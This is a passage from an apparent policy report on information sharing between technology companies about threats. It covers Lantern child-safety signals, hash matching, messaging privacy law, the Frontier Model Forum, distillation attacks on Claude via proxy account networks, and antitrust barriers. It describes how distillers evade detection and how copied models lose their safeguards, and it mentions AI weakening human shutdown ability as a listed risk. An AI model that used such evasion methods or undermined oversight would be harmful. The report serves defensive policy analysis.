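| Web addresses | 574,702 | 18,243 |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 24,905 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 | 609 |
| Account information | 6,941 | 453 |
| Total | 983,602 | 44,210 |

Some of the signals that companies removed in 2025 may date from earlier years.

Members reported acting on about 31,500 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 newly found pieces of content because of Lantern signals. These figures exclude any action the uploading company had already taken. They also exclude matches with accounts the recipient had already removed on its own, as happened when Roblox and Discord checked signals from Meta in a Brazilian case.

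Most of the signals seem unlike the kind of case that Litton describes. Companies tagged 2,375 signals as grooming and 1,215 as sextortion, in which an offender threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim sends more or pays. Together these make up less than 0.4% of the signals. Most of the rest are web addresses and hashes, which are more useful for finding copies of material than for following an offender from one platform to the next.

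The number of accounts acted on also fell, from 100,000 in 2024 to about a third of that in 2025, according to the Tech Coalition. The coalition notes a decline in signals with account information, which may explain part of the fall, but it also warns that companies are still changing how they count. Companies report results voluntarily, and 26 did so for 2025, so the coalition calls its figures a minimum.

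These figures are a minimum for the number of actions, but they do not measure how many of those actions were right. The coalition does not publish how many signals were wrong, how many accounts companies restored on appeal, or how many signals recipients checked without finding anything. Without these numbers, nobody can calculate a false positive rate. Recall is also unknown, because nobody knows how many offenders used several platforms.

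Members may never have properly checked many of the signals. Only five had connected their own software to the database, while 22 used its web interface, which is a slow way to search about two million entries. Fifteen members shared signals in 2025, up from eight the year before, so about half shared none. Some members may be free-riding, but several had only recently joined.

### How hash matching works

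Many platforms check each uploaded file against a list of hashes of known abuse material. This lets them find copies without storing or exchanging the material. *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of hash.

A cryptographic hash, like those in the earlier example of two firms comparing address lists, changes completely if the file changes at all. It almost never matches the wrong file, but an offender can avoid a match by cropping a picture or saving it in a different format.

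A perceptual hash gives similar numbers for pictures that look alike. In a simple version, a program shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for the rest, which gives a hash of 64 digits. Resizing the picture or making it slightly brighter changes few of these digits, so the program counts the digits that differ between two hashes and reports a match if the count is below a set limit.

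The limit on differing digits strongly affects how many false matches a platform gets and how many altered copies it misses. Suppose a platform compares 100 million pictures a day with a list of 408,000, and the digits of unrelated pictures agree only by chance. If the program accepts up to 10 differing digits, two unrelated pictures will match about once in 100 million comparisons. The platform makes about 41 trillion comparisons a day, so it would get about 400,000 false matches a day. If the program accepts up to 4 differing digits, the platform would expect only one or two false matches a day, but it would miss more of the altered copies. Real systems use longer hashes to get a better balance, although real pictures also resemble one another more than random digits do.

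Both kinds of hash detect only material that somebody has already identified, so they miss new images, as well as conversations in which an adult is grooming a child.

### The shared database of terrorist content

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies founded in 2017, runs a database that relies entirely on hashes. At the end of 2024 it held about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, nearly all of them images and videos (GIFCT, 2025). Members share no information about users. As with Lantern, a match triggers no automatic action, and each company decides what to do under its own rules.

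GIFCT's members exchange no account details, so a wrong entry exposes nobody's identity, but the database also cannot help one platform recognise someone another has banned. Lantern can do this, but it protects privacy less.

Deciding what belongs in the database is also harder for terrorism. Sexual images of children are illegal in most countries whoever shares them. A video of an attack may come from a supporter celebrating it, a journalist reporting on it or a researcher keeping evidence, and all three copies have the same hash. About three-quarters of the hashes labelled by type of behaviour are there because the material was judged to glorify terrorism, and people can disagree about that judgement.

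Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback at the end of 2024, most of it agreement. A company deciding how far to trust an entry therefore usually has only the contributor's opinion, although other companies may have checked many of the remaining entries without leaving feedback.

The AI developer Anthropic was one of seven companies that joined in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). The database could help an AI company recognise a known propaganda video or manifesto that a user uploads, but not propaganda that its own model has just written.

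### How one company's mistake spreads

BSR warned that sharing signals could make mistakes more likely and more harmful. Suppose a company flags every message containing a certain word and uploads the results. Other companies cannot see the conversations, so they may read much more into the signal than the first company's evidence supports. If several of them close the same person's accounts, that person may lose their livelihood and contact with friends. BSR also considers wrongful arrest possible, which restoring the accounts would not undo.

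The rule that each recipient must make its own finding should stop most such mistakes if companies follow it. In 2023 BSR found that most participants reviewed signals by hand but that others might act on them automatically. Small companies have few investigators, so they have the most to gain from Lantern but are the least able to check the signals they receive.

Someone who loses an account may never learn that a signal from another company played a part. Members must have an appeals process, but BSR points out that the user has to appeal to each company separately. If five companies close a person's accounts and each appeal has an independent 50% chance of success, the person has about a 3% chance of recovering all five.

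Winning an appeal does not necessarily correct the source of the mistake, because only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it from Lantern. After a removal, the coalition keeps only the date and the type of signal. This protects the people concerned, but it makes the error rate impossible to reconstruct, because outsiders cannot tell how many of the 44,210 removals in 2025 corrected mistakes and how many were due to ordinary limits on storage time.

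Critics also fear that the purpose of a shared database will widen. GIFCT's database began with images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. GIFCT added attackers' recordings of their own violence in 2019 and decided in 2021 to add manifestos and material from far-right groups, Culliford (2021) reported. Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned at the time that "the risks of mistaken takedown only increase" as the database grows. There was a good reason for the change, since the old list consisted largely of Islamist groups and left out other violent movements. But even if each expansion is reasonable, together they can leave users subject to a much broader system than its founders described.

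Lantern has so far been limited to child sexual abuse. It added a tag for sadistic exploitation in 2025, but only for cases with a sexual element. The greater risk may be in grooming, which has no standard definition, so a company could upload an awkward but innocent conversation between an adult and a teenager and believe it had followed the rules.

### Safeguards and their limits

The Tech Coalition commissioned BSR's assessment before Lantern launched. BSR concluded that the programme could fill an important gap in child protection and made 19 recommendations for reducing the risks. By the launch, the coalition had carried out nine and was pursuing or investigating the other ten.

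Applicants must show they have staff trained to investigate signals, and members must complete yearly training and a compliance review. Companies delete signals on a fixed schedule. Since 2025, a company that believes a child was the main offender has had to take extra care to verify this, and it shares the signal only with the company directly concerned.

Members also promise never to accept direct contributions from anyone acting for a government, and they must disclose within 14 days any attempt by officials to gain access. The investigation that began with a police request to Meta shows how hard it is to keep sharing between companies separate from government investigations. Meta shared the results of its own inquiries, so it does not appear to have broken the promise, but police interest in one suspect led other companies to examine their customers.

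Independent checking is the weakest part of these arrangements. BSR recommended looking into outside audits and access for trusted researchers, and in 2023 the coalition promised only to explore whether privacy law would allow them. In 2025 the coalition had BSR review two parts of the programme, the signals about AI-generated material and the admission of financial institutions. These reviews can improve the rules, but measuring errors would require someone independent to compare a sample of signals with the original evidence. The uploading companies hold that evidence, and much of it is private messages.

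### The law on private messages

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 prohibits a company that offers a messaging service to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of stored messages unless an exception applies. The company may give other information about a customer, such as a name or email address, to anyone except a government body.

The exceptions cover reports to NCMEC, disclosures that the sender or a recipient has consented to, and disclosures that a company needs to make to provide its service or protect its own rights and property. None is specifically for warning another company about a dangerous user. Meta therefore takes much less legal risk by telling Discord the name of an account than by sending the conversation that made the account suspicious.

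This makes mistakes harder to avoid. A recipient that read the conversation could better judge whether the first company was right, but reading it would intrude further on everyone who took part, including the child. BSR warned that members might collect and share more personal communications to make their signals useful.

European law also restricts companies' ability to search messages. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, but since 2021 a temporary exception has let providers look for child sexual abuse voluntarily. Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* (2026) explains that the exception covers messaging, webmail and internet telephony.

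The exception lapsed in 2026 after talks between the European Parliament and the member states failed. Parliament had wanted a shorter, narrower extension than the European Commission proposed. In March its members voted against the extension by 311 to 228, and the exception expired after 3 April, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The EU restored it in late July but excluded encrypted messaging services, CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reported. It now runs until April 2028 while negotiations on a permanent law continue. Providers had lacked this legal basis for searching messages for nearly four months, and any that could not search would have had fewer signals to share.

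### What this means for AI conversations

It is unclear how far either law protects a conversation with an AI model. The Stored Communications Act covers services that carry messages or that store or process data for the public. An AI company could argue that it is the recipient of its users' messages and so, like any recipient, may disclose them. A customer could reply that the company processes the data on the customer's behalf. The Act protects such data only if the company has no permission to use it for other purposes, so the answer may depend on whether the contract allows the company to train its models on the conversations.

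The question matters less for evidence of hacking while the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 remains in force, but the Act probably does not cover conversations about biological weapons or propaganda.

In Europe, the rules on private messaging apply to services that connect people with one another. They probably don't cover a private conversation with a chatbot, but they might cover an AI model that takes part in a group chat. General data protection law applies in both cases. The temporary exception to the messaging rules would be of little use to AI companies, because it permits searches only for child sexual abuse.

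AI companies could avoid some of these difficulties by sharing the kinds of signals that Lantern's members share, such as account details and hashes of uploaded files, which reveal less than a conversation does. According to Thorley, GIFCT also uses a hash for text that gives similar results for similar documents. Two AI companies could use a hash like this to recognise a program that an attacker had copied from one company's model into the other's, even after small edits, though not after a thorough rewrite.

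AI companies have so far contributed little to Lantern's evidence about AI. Members shared 5,641 signals about AI-generated or AI-altered abuse material in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. All of them were web addresses supplied by social media companies, and they most often led to services that turn ordinary photographs into nude images. The coalition plans to recruit more companies that offer AI products and to start a working group for them.

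Even with those companies taking part, Lantern's rules would exclude many pieces of an attack split between companies. A signal must relate to a breach of the uploading company's policies, and a person must confirm the breach. This protects users by preventing companies from sharing vague suspicions about them. But if an attacker asks one company's model for an ordinary file-upload program and adds the malicious part elsewhere, the first company has no breach to confirm, so it may not share a signal.

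## AI developers' exchange on model copying, and competition law

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, runs an exchange where those four companies, Amazon and Meta share information about threats to their models. In February 2026 three of the six reported large-scale attempts to copy their models, which gave all six a strong reason to compare what they knew. Four months later the Forum's director told Congress that antitrust law had limited even their conversations about the problem.

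### What the members agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers spent about a year deciding what it should cover. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
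| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Possible attackers, methods of attack, indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, hacking, acting without human control |

Only the threats category resembles the data that banks and online platforms exchange. Vulnerabilities and capabilities are facts about models, so a company can usually describe them without revealing customer information.

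The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses. Members may use what they receive to improve their threat detection, monitoring, safeguards, safety tests and incident response plans. They may also use it to fix weaknesses in their own systems, and to guide safety research, internal policies and the safety training of their models. A company that learns of a flaw in a rival's model can therefore check its own model for the same flaw, but cannot use that information to win the rival's customers. The list does not include joint action against a customer.

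The Frontier Model Forum has published little about the exchange's results. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either honest research or an attack. The May brief calls the first year "promising" and credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms. Neither document gives the number of items shared, the number of contributing companies, or an example of an attack the exchange stopped. The organisations behind Lantern and the US government's exchange at least publish counts of participants and signals.

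The brief also says that a company's lawyers may prefer to tell nobody about a near miss if warning other companies would oblige it to file a formal report with a regulator. The Forum therefore wants governments to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer picks a skill, such as writing software, sends a stronger model many thousands of prompts that call for it, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers during training, or write out its reasoning step by step, which gives the weaker model more to learn from. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about developers who distil someone else's model without permission.

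Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic identified the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to particular researchers |
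| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers | Metadata matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

The total averages just under 700 exchanges per account, which an honest software company could easily reach. Anthropic says the signs were repetition and coordination. A single request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest copying. Finding them takes the same kind of clustering across accounts that can expose a hacking attack split into parts. In DeepSeek's case, groups of accounts were also active at the same times and shared payment methods.

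Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services, which open accounts elsewhere and resell the access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it. Some requests reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, so those companies may have held account details that Anthropic lacked.

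Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so a weekly exchange of warnings would have been too slow to track the change.

Google and OpenAI had published their own accounts on 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic. Google's was part of a regular threat report, and OpenAI's was a letter to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) cites both. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the three companies' disclosures together revealed a pattern of industrial-scale copying by Chinese developers.

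All three companies found evidence of these campaigns in their own records, so a single monitor could see them. Comparing records seems to have helped with attribution rather than detection. Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners confirmed seeing the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. It does not name the partners or say how many accounts matched, so outsiders cannot tell how much these confirmations added to the metadata.

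### Why the copying matters for security

The Forum bases its case for sharing on security, although copying also costs the original developer money. A distilled model acquires the original's skills but may not acquire its safeguards. If its developer then publishes the model for download, nobody can monitor how people use it, and users can cheaply train away any remaining refusals.

Meserole, the Forum's director, testified in June that US models had once been 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. The UK's AI Security Institute also found a shrinking gap in hacking ability between models developers keep on their own servers and models anyone can download. It put the gap at six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. Neither set of figures separates the effect of distillation from the trailing developers'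 own progress, so neither shows how much of the lead better detection would preserve.

### Which signals would match

Just Security lists four kinds of information that companies could compare, taken from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank.

| Signal | A useful match | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | One payment card pays for accounts at two companies | The proxy service uses a new card for each company |
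| Network origin | The same server sends requests to both | Honest customers may use the same proxy |
| Behaviour | Groups of accounts at both start and stop together | The companies may measure behaviour differently |
| Hashed prompts | The same prompt reaches both | A small change of wording gives a different hash |

Comparing hashed prompts works better for detecting distillation than for detecting a divided hacking attack, in which each company receives different requests. A distiller who uses several models has good reason to send them all the same questions, if only to see which gives the best answers. Many distillation prompts also combine fixed instructions with a changing question, so companies can hash the instructions separately and match them even when every question is different.

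A distiller might use too few accounts at any one company to be noticed there. The companies could add up the accounts that use the same instructions, much as the networks in the study by Katti and colleagues added up packets, without showing one another any prompts. Popular instructions from a public guide would also produce a high total, so the companies would need a second sign, such as shared payment cards.

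Privacy should be a smaller obstacle here than in most cases of AI misuse, because instructions that a program sends thousands of times seldom contain anyone's secrets. Account details are more sensitive, since the same lists would include the proxy network's unrelated customers.

### What the companies share in practice

Public accounts of the exchange seem to conflict. Anthropic wrote in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. In April Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. But in June Meserole told a House subcommittee that the members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation,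 and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security goes further, saying that US companies are not working together to stop the copying.

All of these statements except the last can be true. Two companies could exchange a list of suspicious network addresses after their lawyers approved each field, without discussing what either would do next. Anthropic could also have shared indicators directly with individual companies. Just Security's claim is too broad if it includes detection, though it fits what Meserole said about countermeasures.

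In written testimony, Meserole asks for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and adds in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The Forum is not a neutral source on how much the law restricts its members, because they fund it and would benefit from looser rules. However, it has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole said the testimony would not advocate particular measures.

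### Why talking to a competitor is risky

US antitrust law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone can normally refuse to serve a customer it suspects of copying. The legal risk begins when competitors act together, and courts can infer an agreement from what the companies told one another and what they did afterwards.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves (per se), whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which usually has three steps.

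1. The person suing shows that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing choice.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm, or that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Exchanging the network address of a suspected distiller should do well on this test, because it reveals little about prices or plans and each company can still make its own decision. Competitors would learn something about demand if the companies also shared the number of requests from each customer or the features that customers use most. An agreement by all the companies to ban everyone on a shared list could amount to a boycott, and courts treat some boycotts as illegal per se.

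Agreeing to delay releases is riskier still. Just Security suggests that developers might give only trusted partners access to a new model at first, so that distillers cannot reach it. This would work only if every company with a comparable model did the same, since a distiller needs access to just one. But an agreement to hold back products resembles an agreement to limit output, which may be illegal per se.

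A safety motive does little to justify an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' society had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Companies can therefore argue that sharing indicators makes their services more reliable, but would struggle to argue that the public is safer when they compete less.

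In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on how they assess collaborations between competitors. Just Security notes that the guidelines were general and did not deal with AI, but argues that losing them made lawyers less certain. The agencies have asked for comments on a replacement. They had issued nothing on AI security by early August 2026, although their 2014 statement on cyber threats offers a model.

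A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would object to a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both can take months. Neither prevents a private company or customer from suing for three times the actual loss. The potential cost helps explain why a company's lawyers may forbid a conversation they think is probably legal. However, Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

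### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to reduce this uncertainty. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced it in the House. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Schiff's office, argues that developers see distillation attacks first but hesitate to respond together because the law is unclear.

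The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks.

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation that one of them owns, controls or directs, steals, distils or uses a model in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
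3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with serious effects on security or public health.
4. AI substantially weakens the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, contain or shut it down.
5. AI improves AI's own capabilities in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. A model is open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries.

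Companies could exchange information or help one another to deal with these risks if they acted in good faith and no more than an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose. A recipient would need internal controls to keep the information from, say, its sales staff. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model's release, but they would first have to send the Justice Department written notice naming the risk and the restriction. Exchanging information would not require prior notice.

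The protection is an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for a security purpose. By contrast, the 2015 Act on cyber threats requires courts to dismiss many claims promptly. A company that shared information properly under the new bill could still spend years in court proving it.

Even if the defence succeeded, the Justice Department could still obtain a court order against an exchange that was likely to increase the risks overall. The department might do so if several companies agreed to withhold a model that hospitals and power companies needed to find flaws in their own software.

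### How far the bill would reach

The bill would cover evidence that the 2015 Act probably does not, such as conversations in which a user seeks help with a biological weapon. Propaganda would generally remain outside both. The bill's scope would also suit distributed patterns better, because it covers information "relating to" a risk and includes identifying that risk among its permitted purposes, while the 2015 Act covers information that is necessary to describe or identify a threat. Under the bill, two companies looking for a proxy network might therefore be able to compare accounts that neither has flagged. The bill also lacks the 2015 Act's explicit ban on exchanging customer lists, though it does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up a market.

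However, the bill changes only antitrust law, whereas the 2015 Act lets companies share cyber threat indicators despite any other law, including privacy law. Under the bill, developers would still have to comply with the Stored Communications Act and keep any promises to customers that their conversations would stay confidential. Companies could therefore have antitrust permission to share information but still be free to share very little of it.

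The bill also covers less distillation than its sponsors' description suggests. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are companies, so item 1 applies only if China owns, controls or directs them. Otherwise, a US developer would have to use item 6, which expressly treats systematic querying for distillation as unauthorised access. The developer would then need to show that the copying benefited one of the four countries or created a substantial risk of another listed harm, such as the spread of hacking ability. The bill might not cover a company that copied a model only to sell a cheaper coding assistant.

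Both chambers referred the bill to their judiciary committees, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) and PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) record no later step. Supporters had also tried to attach an exemption to other legislation. In June, Latta proposed an earlier version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It protected exchanges of information about coordinated delays, whereas the July bill also protects the agreements to delay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported a similar attempt in the Senate.

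Just Security's article is the fullest public argument for the bill, but Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane, who wrote it, also helped to shape the bill. They developed a proposal on the subject through the Law Reform Institute in 2025, and the institute advised the sponsors' offices, as they disclose at the end of the article. Their account of the law is useful, but their conclusion that abuse of the bill is "highly unlikely" deserves caution because they are assessing their own work.

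### The case against an exemption

By September the debate had moved from sharing threat data to slowing down AI development. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked Congress whether rivals could legally coordinate a slowdown. A week later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a suit that accuses the four companies of having already coordinated one, which may have harmed paying subscribers.

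Officials and critics doubted the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits to development. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

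Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for rules that reduced competition. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law.

The Chamber had asked these experts about slowing or coordinating releases, and the officials' remarks also concerned a slowdown. Both sets of comments are much weaker evidence against a rule that lets companies compare payment cards. The administration itself promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. The bill may suffer from covering both exchanges of information and agreements to delay releases, since its sponsors could protect the exchanges alone.

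Exchanging information can still lead to a cartel. People who meet to discuss distillers could easily move on to discussing who should have access to a new model, and then when each company plans to release one. The bill would not protect an exchange of prices, but someone has to discover the exchange before a court can examine it. Companies would not have to report exchanges of information, and the department would have to keep notices of joint delays from the public, so a rival or customer harmed by an agreement might never learn of it.

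Smaller developers also complain that, if the Forum's exchange works, its members will be better protected from copying than the companies trying to catch up with them. The exchange began with the Forum's six members, which do not include SpaceXAI or any start-up. The Forum plans to admit other leading developers to the agreement, which would help SpaceXAI sooner than a small start-up. Just Security cites the Forum's limited membership as an argument for the bill, because the bill's protection would apply to companies of any size. But a small company would still need someone willing to share information with it.

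A developer also has a commercial interest in treating a rival as an attacker. In most threat sharing, the suspect is a thief or a spy, and nobody's sales depend on calling them one, but a distiller is usually building a competing product. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where "industry standard practice begins" in its report on Anthropic's accusations. Anthropic also has a political interest, because it supports US controls on chip exports and presents the alleged copying campaigns as a reason to keep them. These interests don't make its findings wrong, but outsiders cannot check the findings because Anthropic has not published the metadata behind them.

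Mistakes are likely even if every company is honest. Researchers who test models, and businesses that use them to sort documents, also send large batches of nearly identical prompts. If competitors act on a shared list without checking it, a start-up could lose access to most of the leading US models at once. Lantern's rule that each recipient must investigate for itself would help here too, and would make an illegal boycott harder to allege.

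### Law or rivalry

Companies and their advisers mostly blame the law for the lack of cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries in private discussions. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that cautious legal teams would block significant contact between ordinary staff of competing companies. Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too. A company that would rather not share anyway can use antitrust as a convenient explanation. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI supports the bill partly because companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent", according to a statement published by the Office of Representative Whitesides.

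The Forum's record fits both explanations. Its members exchanged jailbreaks under the same antitrust law that supposedly prevented them from discussing countermeasures to distillation. The law would explain this difference, since fixing a flaw in one's own model harms no competitor, while a joint response to distillation may shut one out. Rivalry would also explain it, since a jailbreak reveals little about a company's business, whereas a useful report on distillation may reveal its customers, its detection methods and which of its model's skills others most want to copy.

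The developers also differ in how much they gain from stopping distillation. MiniMax's switch to Anthropic's new model suggests that distillers target the strongest model they can reach. The leading company therefore gains most from shared warnings, while a company that is behind may spend money on reports that mainly protect the leader. If the lead changes often, every company has some reason to contribute, because it may later be the one that needs protection.

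Antitrust law is probably the main barrier to joint action against distillers, because the legal risk is real and copying hurts all the leading developers. It is less likely to be the main barrier to pooling ordinary conversations, because even with full antitrust immunity, a developer would be reluctant to show competitors how its customers use its models, and contracts and privacy law would often forbid it. Experience with the 2015 Act also suggests that an exemption might help only modestly, since some companies still cited antitrust worries years after Congress exempted them.

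Without waiting for Congress, the members could test whether competition law explains how little they share. They could ask the Justice Department to review a narrow plan to compare payment cards, network addresses and hashed prompts, with each company deciding for itself how to respond to a match. The review might take months, but their agreement has been in force since March 2025. If the department approved the plan and the companies still shared little, rivalry would be the more likely explanation.

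## Plans for a shared body to monitor AI

AI developers that refuse to show their records to a competitor might still show them to a body that no competitor controls. The US government has been planning one such body, an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) for AI, since July 2025. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a centre where AI companies and intelligence agencies would exchange secret information. More than 120 technology organisations want to exchange reports of AI incidents, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should connect data on how people use AI with data on the harm it does. Cloud companies that host several developers' models, and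 outside assessors that work inside more than one developer, might also see patterns that a single developer cannot.

| Design | Who contributes | Data | Who analyses it | Legal basis | Could it find a distributed pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | AI companies, infrastructure operators, government | Threat information | Undecided | Probably the 2015 Act | Unlikely |
| Threat fusion centre | AI companies, intelligence agencies | Suspicious behaviour, risky prompts and outputs, secret intelligence | Staff with security clearance from both sides | Needs new protections | If one part already looks suspicious |
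| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Organisations that have had an AI incident | Reports of incidents and near misses | Participants, under independent governance | Existing law | Repeated failures |
| Government monitoring | Model hosts, application developers, the public | Totals by industry, region and use, and incident reports | Governments and outside researchers | Voluntary agreements or reporting laws | Harm spread across an industry |
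| Cloud monitoring | The cloud company alone | Requests to every model it hosts | The cloud company | Contracts | Yes, within one cloud |
| Embedded assessors | One AI company at a time | Internal records within an agreed scope | The assessor | An agreement with each company | Probably not under present terms |

### The planned AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to create the AI-ISAC, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its members would probably tell one another about threats such as autonomous malware and flaws in AI models, and brief the government, which could then warn other industries. This is indicator sharing, so the centre would pass on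 only known threats.

Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a "pre-decisional memo" was still circulating within the government and he knew of no launch date for the AI-ISAC. CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* reported that Andersen also wanted to avoid a government body that ran parallel to industry's own efforts. In August Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wrote that the AI sector still lacked ways to share information and coordinate with the government, which suggests that the AI-ISAC had not opened.

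It has also become less clear which agency would lead it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to classify AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity. In Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026), a former DHS official predicted a turf war over that role. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reported that CISA had no visible part in it. A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported experts' warnings that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

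Trump's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed how to get infrastructure operators to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Such reports could help AI developers, which often see an attacker's requests but not the damage.

CISA's Gold Eagle, a narrower scheme, suggests that plans of this kind can shrink. In July 2026 the government described it as a broad system for coordinating work on software flaws found with AI. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), by 14 August CISA had reduced it to sorting reports and removing duplicates before the reports enter an existing system. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by the law firm Wiley, adds that Gold Eagle does not replace existing ways to disclose flaws. Counting the duplicates before removing them might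 be useful, because if several people find the same flaw in one week, attackers may have found it too.

### The case for using existing centres

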